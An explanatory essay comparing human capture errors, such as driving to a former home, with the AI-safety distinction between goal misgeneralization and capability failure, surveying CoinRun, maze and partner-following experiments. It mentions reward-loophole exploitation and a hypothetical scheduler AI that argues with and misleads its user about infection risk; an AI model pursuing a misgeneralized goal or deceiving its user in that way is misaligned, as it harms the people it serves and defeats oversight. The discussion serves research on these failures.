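# Are Human Capture Errors Goal Misgeneralization or Capability Failure?

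## Driving to the old house and the two ways to classify it

A capture error is an everyday slip in which a familiar, well-practised routine replaces the similar action that a person intended. In *Out of Habit* (2020), the philosopher Santiago Amaya describes someone who has just moved house and sets off for home, but ends up driving to the old place. The driver has not forgotten the move, and is on the way back from returning the rental truck. They also drive competently, stopping at red lights, staying in their lane and taking every turn to the old house in the right order.

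Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation, and the distinction seems to suit this case. In a capability failure, the system lacks a skill that the intended goal requires there. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Driving skilfully to the wrong address sounds like goal misgeneralization. But the driver wanted to reach the new house all along, so it is strange to blame a wrong goal, and it is unclear which category fits, if either does.

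### Slips, mistakes and capture errors

Much of the psychological vocabulary comes from Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), which examined roughly 1,000 incidents. Norman collected 200 of them himself, and many of the others came from the British psychologist James Reason and from studies of pilot error. He defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and sorted slips by when something goes wrong: while the person forms the intention, while the intention activates the routines that will carry it out, or while those routines wait for the right moment to start. He summarized capture errors as "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior," and placed them in the second group, faulty activation.

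Norman did not count choosing the wrong goal, deciding badly or reasoning badly about a problem as slips. He and Reason call these mistakes. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman writes that a slip has a correct goal but flawed execution, while in a mistake the goal or the plan is itself wrong, though the person may carry it out perfectly. His example of a mistake is the airliner known as the Gimli Glider, which had to make an emergency landing after someone worked out the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms. A mover who misremembers the new address and drives carefully to the wrong street would also be making a mistake. The mover who drives to the old house, however, has the right address in mind, or at least would give it correctly if asked.

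The evidence behind these categories is anecdotal, as Norman acknowledged. He gave no percentages, because people choose which of their errors to write down and the records are incomplete. James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips as "strong habit intrusions", his name for capture errors. The philosopher Myrto Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, traces estimates of up to 40 per cent to diary studies, which share the problem of selective recording. Capture errors are common and take a recognisable form, but their exact share of slips is much less certain.

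Norman explains capture errors using schemas, stored units of knowledge that each control some stretch of action. An intention is the topmost schema. Once active, it activates the schemas below it, such as those for braking, avoiding obstacles and following the route. Each of these runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. The more active a schema is, the less exact the match needs to be. A practised driver therefore only has to decide to go home, and can chat to a passenger for most of the way. Suppose the driver instead wants to go to the fish store, which is just off the usual route. The driver remembers this trip as the route home plus one deviation, and the deviation has to be active when the car reaches the critical turn. If its activation is too low, the stronger routine continues, because the road ahead still matches the next step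 of the route home.

A capture error therefore requires two sequences that share a stretch, one of them far more familiar than the other, and a lapse of attention where they diverge. The unfamiliar sequence seldom captures the familiar one. Norman adds that skilled people make more of these errors than beginners, in part because they have automated the action and may not be paying attention when the plan requires something different. This makes it harder to attribute the drive to the old house to a lack of skill, since a learner who still had to think about every junction would be less likely to make the mistake.

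The same theory helps explain how a driver could reach the old driveway without noticing the mistake. To detect a slip, some process has to compare what the person is doing with what the person intended, and Norman points out that this works only if both are described at the same level. "Drive home" is an abstract intention, while moving the right hand down and the left hand up on a steering wheel is a movement that could lead to either house. Checking the steering would not catch the error, because each turn is well executed. The driver would have to check the destination, and a driver deep in thought may not do that until the car stops.

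### How AI researchers divide failures

The AI categories come from machine learning, mostly from a branch called reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, designers place a system in an environment, such as a video game, and give it a numerical score, the reward, for doing what they want. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system so that its actions earn more reward. The trained system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Researchers then test the policy, sometimes in situations that differ from those in training. They call this difference a distribution shift.

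An agent (a system that acts) can score badly after a distribution shift in very different ways. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an agent that no longer does anything sensible with one that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues write that earlier research had mostly looked at the first kind of failure, and they wanted to draw attention to the second.

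One agent can show both kinds of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles, whose task is to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The agent does not know the order at the start of an episode, but in training it earns its reward by following a bot that always visits the spheres correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead swapped the bot for one that always took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It steered around the obstacles as ably as before but kept following the bot and incurring penalties, even though it could observe them and the sensible response would have been to stop following and explore.

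The difference matters in practice. An agent that stands still in this world scores about zero, while one that skilfully follows the wrong partner gets a large negative score. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with intact skills and a wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent poses only a risk of accidents.

"Goal" has a minimal meaning here. The intended goal is the one people judge the behaviour against; for the agent with the spheres, the designers set it. The behavioural goal is any goal an observer can ascribe because the behaviour serves it, even if nothing inside the system represents that goal. Saying that the agent had the goal of following its partner means that its movements served that goal very well and the intended goal badly.

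### Four cases

In Case A, a person who has moved drives to the old house. William James describes a similar case in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Returning to Paris after ten years, he found himself in the street where he had attended school for one winter. He became lost in thought, and when he next noticed his surroundings he was many streets away, on the stairs to the apartment where he had lived at the time. The routine he had learned by walking home from school that winter had survived a decade without practice.

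Case B is Norman's driver, who means to stop at the fish store but arrives, in Norman's words, "home, fishless". This driver has not moved house, so the usual route still leads home. The same drive would be right on most other evenings, but it is wrong on this one because of the errand.

Case C also comes from James, and Norman calls it the classic example of a capture error. A very absent-minded person goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner, takes off one garment after another, and gets into bed. The first movements are the same as those of going to bed, and the rest of the bedtime routine follows. It is harder to say that this behaviour has a goal of its own. Driving across a town requires responding to traffic, so it is natural to speak of a destination. The diner's behaviour could be a chain in which each movement sets off the next, which is how James thought habits worked. Psychologists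 still disagree about this. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reject the view that habits depend on goals and argue that contexts activate habitual responses directly.

In Case D, a different mover heads for the new house with full attention but gets lost because they don't know the streets. This is a capability failure, since the driver lacks knowledge that the intended goal requires and no routine has taken over. Mylopoulos gives a similar example of a novice who tries a first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand. The novice has carried out the intention incorrectly but has not slipped, because slips are failures to do what one already knows how to do.

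In Norman's theory, Cases A and B are nearly the same, but they may differ in a way that matters for the comparison with AI. Reason's list of occasions when capture errors are likely has separate entries for changes of goal that require leaving an established routine and changes in local conditions that require altering one. The fish-store driver's goal had changed. For changed conditions, Reason gives the example of a bus driver in Wales who, in 1982, took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Case A is hard to classify because the answer depends on how the mover's goal is described. If the goal is "go home", it is the same as last month and the location of home has changed, but if it is "go to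 this address", the goal is new.

### Why the two classifications do not line up

Slips have the right goal and bad execution, so they sound like capability failures. Mistakes can have the wrong goal and good execution, so they sound like goal misgeneralization. If this resemblance were enough to classify them, capture errors would be capability failures, because they are slips.

The matching fails first for mistakes, which fall into both AI categories. The lost driver in case D meant to turn left and did, but the plan was wrong. That is a mistake in Norman's terms and a capability failure in AI terms. A person who pursues the wrong thing altogether has also made a mistake, but that one resembles a wrong goal.

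Slips are also hard to classify. The mover in case A has the right goal in Norman's sense, but drives skilfully and by an efficient route to the old house, so an observer could easily ascribe to the drive the behavioural goal of getting there. It is also hard to identify a skill the mover lacks. Amaya describes a slip as a case where you set out to do something you normally know how to do and, without changing your mind, end up doing something else. That suggests an execution failure, in which the person has the needed skill and the right goal but does not apply them on this occasion, and such a failure has no obvious place in the AI pair.

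Norman compares the behaviour with what the person intended, while Shah and colleagues compare it with the goal the designers set and then look for another goal that the behaviour serves. They do not need to find an intention inside the system, and there may not be one. With a human driver, we could look for the goal in the intention to go to the new house or in the routine that leads to the old one, and how we classify case A may depend on which we choose.

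Behaviour alone will often not settle which classification is right. Amaya's main example is the death of Oscar Grant, whom a police officer shot on a railway platform in Oakland in 2009. The officer said that he had meant to use his taser. The prosecution argued that he had fired the gun on purpose. The defence argued that he had drawn it out of habit, having practised for many hours with the gun and only a few with the taser. Amaya accepts that it was a slip, but allows that the officer's state of mind may have been different, and adds that an officer who intended to shoot would probably have moved in much the same way. Similarly, someone following the mover's car across town would see a person driving quite competently to the old house, whether or not the mover meant to go there.

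## What goal misgeneralization requires

The two 2022 papers that introduced goal misgeneralization define it slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximize some reward, and then change something about its environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Their definition concerns behaviour, since the agent only has to appear to optimize that other reward, and they add a formula for judging whether behaviour looks goal-directed.

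Shah and colleagues give three conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new situation, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal. Their definition covers anything that learns, whereas the one from Langosco and colleagues covers only reinforcement learning.

The more important difference is that Shah and colleagues require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. Suppose a game agent has learned to fetch a coin from the end of a level. The designers then move the coin to a high ledge that the agent doesn't know how to climb, and it runs past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues could call this goal misgeneralization, since the agent ran capably to the wrong place. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have got the coin anyway.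 Similarly, someone who has moved house but drives to the old one because they never learned the way to the new one would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. The classification therefore depends heavily on what "capable" means. Shah and colleagues offer a test, which they call provisional, based on how quickly someone could tune the system to do the task.

Neither definition covers cases where the designers rewarded the wrong thing. An agent that exploits a loophole in its reward scores well while doing something the designers didn't want. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the same reward it trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates the two problems, but defines goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data". That definition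 has no condition about skill, so it could include many capability failures.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

The report's example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Langosco and colleagues used in 2022. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns points only by touching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 software-generated levels, so an agent could not do well by memorizing a few. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

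For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent mostly ignored it and continued to the end of the level, handling obstacles as it had before. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The researchers think going right was probably easier to learn.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so they worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the far right missed the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that it was not completely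 indifferent to coins.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same basic result. But their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin, so it probably touched coins only by accident. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents pursue coins anywhere in the level.

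The same game can produce a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues showed this in their slides for a 2022 conference talk. They left the coin in its usual place but changed the contrast of the image the agent sees, and the agent could no longer play properly.

In another 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner during training, and made the region larger and larger. To their surprise, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable guide well before then.

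A third game has keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen. The wrong goal, collecting keys, had been a useful step towards the right one in training, and the agent kept pursuing it when extra keys were no longer useful.

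### When the skill survives and the guidance is bad

The agent that follows its partner around the coloured spheres is different because nobody designed it to fail. Shah and colleagues took an existing agent and tested it with new partners. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone. It never received reward for the following itself.

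When paired with an "anti-expert", a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent scored far worse than one that moved at random. With this partner, the agent could still navigate, which it could not do when its view was flipped.

The anti-expert case may still not be purely about goals, because noticing that a guide is unreliable is also a skill. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent, moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither would be enough to discover the right order alone.

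Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a related problem in agents that plan by generating their own targets. Most of these agents accepted every target they generated, including impossible ones. Adding a component that learned to judge whether a target was feasible significantly improved performance. An agent without such a component pursues the wrong target because it is bad at evaluating targets, so it has both a wrong goal and a missing skill.

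A cleaner example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and, once the user had told it, answered 8. It could clearly do the sum. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and all ten examples were consistent with both that goal and the intended one. Of all the 2022 cases, this probably looks most like a slip.

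In these experiments the researchers changed the situation, but an agent can also change it by succeeding. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it gained points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields over apples.

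The agent took more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes, but it did not prefer shields every time. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

### How often the two goals have to differ

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that a few counterexamples during training, which seemed to be enough in CoinRun, are enough only for some tasks. They built new grid-world versions of the maze and of keys and chests, and varied the share of training levels in which the wrong goal led to worse results than the right one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

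With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until around 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. The maze with keys and chests also required about 10%. In a third maze, where the wrong goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

Rare counterexamples may fail to correct an agent because they can lower its average reward only slightly. Scale the rewards so that the worst possible total in a level is 0 and the best is 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

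Training finds a policy that is within some margin ε of perfect, but never perfect. If α is no larger than ε, the policy with the wrong goal falls within that margin, so training can produce it. With a margin of 0.05, for example, counterexamples in 2% of levels would not rule it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Their theorem establishes that training can end with the wrong goal, but not how likely that is.

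They propose training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the reward the best policy would get in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner, so this method will keep giving it those levels. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best possible score on any mix of levels.

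Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods tested succeeded when 1% of levels were counterexamples, while ordinary training failed. In keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past scores, which were a poor guide because the agent seldom did well when chests were scarce. A regret-based method also can't help if the levels that separate the goals never appear and it can't create them.

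At the other extreme, the two goals have the same set of best policies in every training situation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

Their example is a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer's training labels are all correct, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same answers in training. The two goals differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that pursues an unintended goal if the method could produce any agent that does best in training, and the unintended goal fits the training equally well but leads to very bad results elsewhere.

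Their definition of goal misgeneralization is also stricter than the 2022 ones in that it requires the agent to pursue the wrong goal optimally in the new situation. Taken literally, this would exclude a driver who made one unnecessary detour on the way to the old house, unless we described the driver's goal so precisely that it included the detour. But the definition does not separately require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, so on that point it is closer to Langosco and colleagues' definition.

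### Whether the other goal is more than a description

A determined observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what their agents did. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. To distinguish these goals, they ran a further test with a wall the agent could pass through. They needed only one plausible goal other than the coin to support their basic claim.

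An ascribed goal is more convincing if it predicts behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents trained to find coloured shapes in small mazes. They placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. An agent with consistent preferences should behave as if each object had a score, choosing the higher-scoring one more often. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although the agents had never had to choose between two objects like these in training.

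Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first object, including some that the second object lacked. So, at least in these mazes, agents can keep a goal after the training that made it useful has ended.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

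An agent can also be drawn to something without having it as a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moves around a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached its goal every time. A useless key still influenced its behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in the games described in its training data. This resembles the agent that collected too many keys. But if the model picks up a useless key and still reaches its goal, it has only wasted some steps.

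### Four requirements

Together, these definitions and results give four requirements against which to test the drive to the old house:

1. **Goals that agreed and then parted.** The system learned in situations where two goals called for the same behaviour, or nearly always did, and then met a situation where they call for different behaviour.
2. **Retained capability.** In the new situation, the system still has the skills that the intended goal requires.
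3. **Another goal.** An observer can ascribe to the behaviour some goal other than the intended one, because the behaviour serves it well.
4. **A missed goal.** The behaviour does not achieve the intended goal.

The requirement that the system retain its capability comes from the stricter definition by Shah and colleagues. Readers who prefer the looser definition can instead require only that the system still act capably in some way, and the mover who never learned the new route would then meet the requirement. The wording is "nearly always" because the two goals never matched perfectly in the keys-and-chests example, and because of the 2025 experiments.

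Langosco and colleagues add that training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise an agent tends to memorize a sequence of actions that fails when anything changes. They also warn that goal misgeneralization requires goals that agree in training and diverge afterward, but that such goals do not guarantee it, because the agent may still learn the intended one.

### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

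Some people who work on AI alignment dislike the term "misgeneralization" because it suggests that training points to one correct way of behaving in new situations and that the system got it wrong. They argue that training doesn't single out one correct way. If every training level rewards both getting the coin and going right, an agent that goes right fits its training as well as one that looks for the coin. On their view, calling this an error means only that the designers wanted something else.

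The agent that chose the yellow gem makes this objection hard to dismiss. It had trained on yellow lines, and nothing in its training showed whether the goal was the color or the shape. Langosco and colleagues call its choice goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behavior would have been a success.

Defenders of the term reply that it concerns only behavioural goals. During training, an observer could describe the CoinRun agent equally well as getting coins or as going right. Once the coin moves, only the second description still fits. The "mis" means that the description that stopped fitting is the one the designers cared about. Programmers similarly say that a program did the wrong thing even when it ran exactly as written.

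The reply is good, but it makes the label less informative. If the term concerns only behaviour, it can't explain why the behaviour went wrong. An agent that represents the end of the level as a destination and one that has only learned to keep pressing right could both qualify.

The drive to the old house could therefore count as goal misgeneralization even if the driver had the new address in mind, because we don't have to find a wrong goal in the driver's head. We would still need to explain why the right address didn't affect the driving. The objection about correctness is weaker here than for the yellow gem, because drivers who end up outside their old house don't need a designer to tell them they have gone to the wrong place.

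## Whether moving house is a change between training and test

Goal misgeneralization requires two goals that lead to the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later. In AI experiments, researchers usually set this up by deciding when training stops, what changes for the test and how to score the result. The driver who ended up at the old house was not in an experiment, so we have to decide which parts of the driver's life count as training and test, and how to score the result.

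### Training, test and score for a driver

The driver's training was the years of leaving work, taking the same turns and arriving at the house where they lived. During those years, "get home" and "get to the old house" required the same turns every evening. Shah and colleagues call a circumstance that never varied during training a "fixed" feature. Their example is the absence of a pandemic, and the driver's home address was fixed in the same sense.

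The test period is the first few weeks after someone moves house. In *Old habits die hard*, Walker, Thomas and Verplanken (2015) studied a similar change, the relocation of a British environmental charity's headquarters to another town. They assessed workers 19 months before the office move, then one week and four weeks after it. Travel habits weakened straight after the move. Among workers who changed their means of transport, the old habit then faded gradually while the new one grew. Someone who moves house probably also has both habits for a while, but the study covered how people travelled, not which route they took, so the timing may differ.

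We score the driver's behaviour against the driver's own intention. *Pop quiz*, a post about classifying AI failures, points out that scoring behaviour in situations that never came up in training is difficult because someone has to choose a counterfactual, meaning a view of what feedback the behaviour would have received. This is easy in CoinRun, because a program awards the points, and fairly easy in the driver's case too. A year before the move, the driver would surely have said no if we had asked, "If you had already sold this house, would arriving here still count as getting home?"

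It is harder to say what kind of change the move was. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), a paper on detecting when a prediction system's surroundings have changed, distinguishes real drift from virtual drift. In real drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input x has a different right answer y. In virtual drift, only p(x) changes, so different inputs appear but each keeps the same right answer. Moving the coin in CoinRun is virtual drift, since the agent sees new pictures but the right move for any given picture hasn't changed. Moving house seems to be real drift, since the junction near the office looks the same as it did last month but the correct turn is now left instead of right.

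Whether moving house is a change between training and test depends on what we include in the input. If the input is only the road, then the driver's old lessons have become false, and the comparison with CoinRun is doubtful. But Shah and colleagues allow the input to be the entire history of what a system has observed, and the driver's history includes packing the boxes and collecting the new keys. With that history included, tonight's input is new even though the road is the same, and "go where you live" still gives the right answer. The cases still differ in that the CoinRun agent can see the coin, while nothing on the road shows the driver that home has moved.

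### Getting home or reaching an address

If the driver's goal is to get home, that goal stays the same when home moves, as the cheese did in the maze. This fits the formal definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues well. They define α as the share of training situations that separate the two goals, and β as the share of situations that do so afterwards. A situation counts only if pursuing the wrong goal as well as possible could lose more than some amount C. Their definition requires β to be larger than α, and they are mainly interested in cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. For the mover, α is about zero because going to the old house used to be the same as going home, and β is one because every drive home now separates the two goals. Someone who moved only two doors down would lose very little by parking in the old driveway, so those drives might not count.

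If the goal is to reach a particular address, moving house changes the goal. The driver never practised the old routine as a way to reach the new address, and driving to the old house would still earn full reward under the old goal. In Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, the environment changes while the intended reward stays the same, so this error does not fit. Similarly, if researchers trained a mouse to find cheese and then decided that they wanted it to find water, it would not be goal misgeneralization if the mouse went for the cheese.

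Philosophers call these two readings *de dicto* and *de re*. On the *de dicto* reading of "the driver wants to go home", the driver wants to reach whatever place fits the description "home". On the *de re* reading, the driver wants to reach a certain house, which happens to be home. The same choice comes up in defining AI alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what a person wants *de dicto*, so an AI that is wrong about what the person wants can still be aligned. According to the essay, a *de re* definition would be defensible too.

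For a driver who has moved house, "get home" seems the better description of the goal. It matches how the driver would have described the goal a year earlier, and it explains why the driver learned the route. Psychologists don't have to choose between descriptions, since *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* treats both kinds of change as causes of slips. The choice matters under the AI definitions, because they require the intended goal to stay the same.

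Case B, the driver who forgets to stop at the fish store, fits worst. Described narrowly, the goal has changed from home last night to the fish store tonight. We could describe it more broadly as "make the stops I planned and then go home", which is the same every evening. But then nothing else has changed either, since the roads, the shop and the house are where they were and the driver has presumably run errands before. If one evening in twenty has always included an errand, α and β are both 5% and there is no shift. An error on one of those evenings would be a failure on a kind of case the driver had already practised.

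Case C, the diner who undresses and gets into bed, has much the same problem. "Dress for dinner" is a different goal from "go to bed", and under a broader goal such as "change for whatever comes next", the world is still the same in training and test. Case C might fit slightly better than case B if the diner hardly ever dressed for dinner, since undressing in the bedroom would then have led to bed almost every time.

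The Welsh bus driver who took a double-decker under a low bridge is a better example of a change between training and test than any of these cases. His goal was to complete the route safely, as on any other day, and it is hard to describe that goal as new. As long as he drove a single-decker there, "follow the usual road" and "follow a road the bus fits under" meant taking the same road. So some capture errors do follow such a change, including case A if we accept that the goal of the driver in that case was to get home.

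### The argument that the mover qualifies

Written out in full, the argument for case A has five premises:

1. For years, getting home and getting to the old house called for the same turns.
2. Those drives shaped the routine, and nothing about how they ended favoured one goal over the other.
3. Before and after the move, the driver's goal is to get home.
4. After the move, the two goals call for different turns.
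5. The drive to the old house happens because of what the driver learned on the earlier drives.

If all five are true, the driver learned where two goals agreed and went wrong, because of that learning, where they parted.

Few would dispute that the two goals used to agree and now don't. The claim that nothing favoured either goal is slightly too strong, because most people have moved before or spent a fortnight in a rented cottage, and so have had a few evenings when "home" was somewhere else. But a few counterexamples may not be enough, since the mouse needed them in about 10% of its mazes. Whether the goal stayed the same depends on how we describe it. The claim most open to challenge is that the error comes from the earlier drives.

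### The driver already knew

A learner that generalizes badly draws the wrong conclusion about a new case from old ones. The mover seems to have drawn the right conclusion, since they know that they have moved and planned to go to the new house, but they failed to act on it.

The driver returning the rental truck has presumably already been to the new house that day, to unload the furniture. The systems in the AI experiments usually had no such earlier exposure to the test setting. Langosco and colleagues kept the test environment out of training in nearly all their experiments, and Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the system fails "zero-shot", without any chance to adjust to the new setting.

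There is some experimental evidence that knowing about a change doesn't prevent this kind of error. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, had people put a coloured cover on their front-door key and a different colour on a dummy key. After three or six weeks, participants received a text message with instructions to switch the covers. For the next four days, participants recorded what they did first each time they came home, on a scale from taking the right key at once to putting the dummy in the lock.

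After the switch, participants reported more mistakes than just before it, and choosing the key took them more time and effort. It took more effort even than at the very beginning, when the covers were new. Yet participants knew about the switch, and several mentioned afterwards that they had memorized the correct colour right away. The evidence for extra effort is stronger than the evidence for more mistakes. The increase in mistakes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) with about 40 participants, and the scale counted a moment's hesitation as a partial mistake.

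One answer to the objection is that knowing the relevant fact doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues count as goal misgeneralization an imagined case in which an AI scheduler learned before the Covid pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. During the pandemic, it books a restaurant even though it knows she would prefer a video call. But when Alice asks for a video call, the scheduler argues and misleads her about the risk of infection, whereas the mover would turn the car round if a passenger said "we don't live there any more".

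A better answer is that a person may learn in more than one way. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how AI systems might come to want things, describes the brain as continuously running two learning processes. One learns facts, and it can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda just from being told. The other adjusts desires in response to pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and the essay suggests that habits depend on it. The essay describes goal misgeneralization as motivations going wrong because desires failed to update. If the brain does work this way, news of the move could correct the driver's beliefs immediately without changing the routine. The key experiment doesn't establish this theory, but its results are what we would expect if the theory were true.

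Whether the move counts as a change between training and test depends partly on whether we are testing the routine or the whole person. The routine formed entirely on drives to the old house, and it now runs when that is the wrong destination, so case A meets the requirement for the routine alone. The goals have also diverged for the whole person, but the person has already worked out that they should drive to the new house, so calling the error a failure to generalize is misleading.

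### People never stop learning

Another objection is that people don't have separate training and test phases. The researchers who moved the coin had finished training their agent, but a driver learns something from every trip, including the one to the wrong house. Most current AI models are more like the agent than the driver. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk on systems that keep learning during use, says researchers often describe modern models as lacking this ability, and warns that many alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model.

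Shah and colleagues reply that whenever a system acts, we can count everything it has experienced so far as training and the present action as a test. They demonstrate this in a game called Tree Gridworld, with an agent that never stops learning.

The game is a ten-by-ten grid with ten trees. The agent gets one point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), with a minimum of one in a million. The chance is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. With none left, the agent would wait a million steps on average for a new one. The best strategy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

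At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid stayed nearly full. As its score rose, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and in most of the 256 copies of the game it chopped down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end it chopped very little when six or fewer trees were standing and much more when there were seven or more. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent could not recover.

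Until just before the trees ran out, getting better at chopping had always brought the agent more reward. That experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and only a skilled agent could reach the point where the two goals required different behavior. Continual learning eventually corrected the agent, but only after the trees had run out.

The reply partly applies to the driver. At tonight's junction, every earlier drive is training and the next turn is a test, so continued learning is no reason to reject the comparison. But training then also includes the move itself and the plan the driver made before setting off. Unlike the tree-chopping agent, which had little experience of running out of trees when it first destroyed them, the driver has already learned the crucial fact. Drawing the line this way therefore strengthens the objection that the driver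 already knew.

It also makes the date of the error matter. Suppose the driver made 1,250 trips to the old house, 250 a year for five years. If people needed the same 10% of counterexamples as the mouse, correcting the routine would take about 139 drives to the new house, or more than six months of working days. People are probably quicker than that, since Walker and colleagues found a new travel habit growing within four weeks. The comparison with a freshly tested agent is strongest on the first evening, when the routine has had almost no chance to adjust. After six months it is much weaker, because the driver has made the correct trip more than a hundred times. Time alone doesn't weaken it. William James walked to his old Paris apartment after ten years away, but he had presumably never set out from that school street for a different home in the meantime.

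## Whether the driver lacked a capability or failed to use one

Driving to the old house can be goal misgeneralization only if the driver still had the skills to reach the new one. Otherwise it is a capability failure. The driver in case A seems to have had those skills, and had probably driven to the new house that day. But on this trip the driver went to the old house, so we need a way to tell whether someone lacks a skill or has it and didn't use it.

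### What a reminder would fix

Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task would be quick compared with having it learn the task from scratch. The tuning could involve rewording the prompt or training the model a little more on a few examples.

A passenger's remark is the nearest thing to a prompt in a car. If a passenger says "we don't live there any more", the driver in case A turns round and goes to the new house. The same remark does not help the driver in case D, who already has the right destination in mind but is lost in unfamiliar streets. By this test, the driver in case A was capable of getting home and the driver in case D was not.

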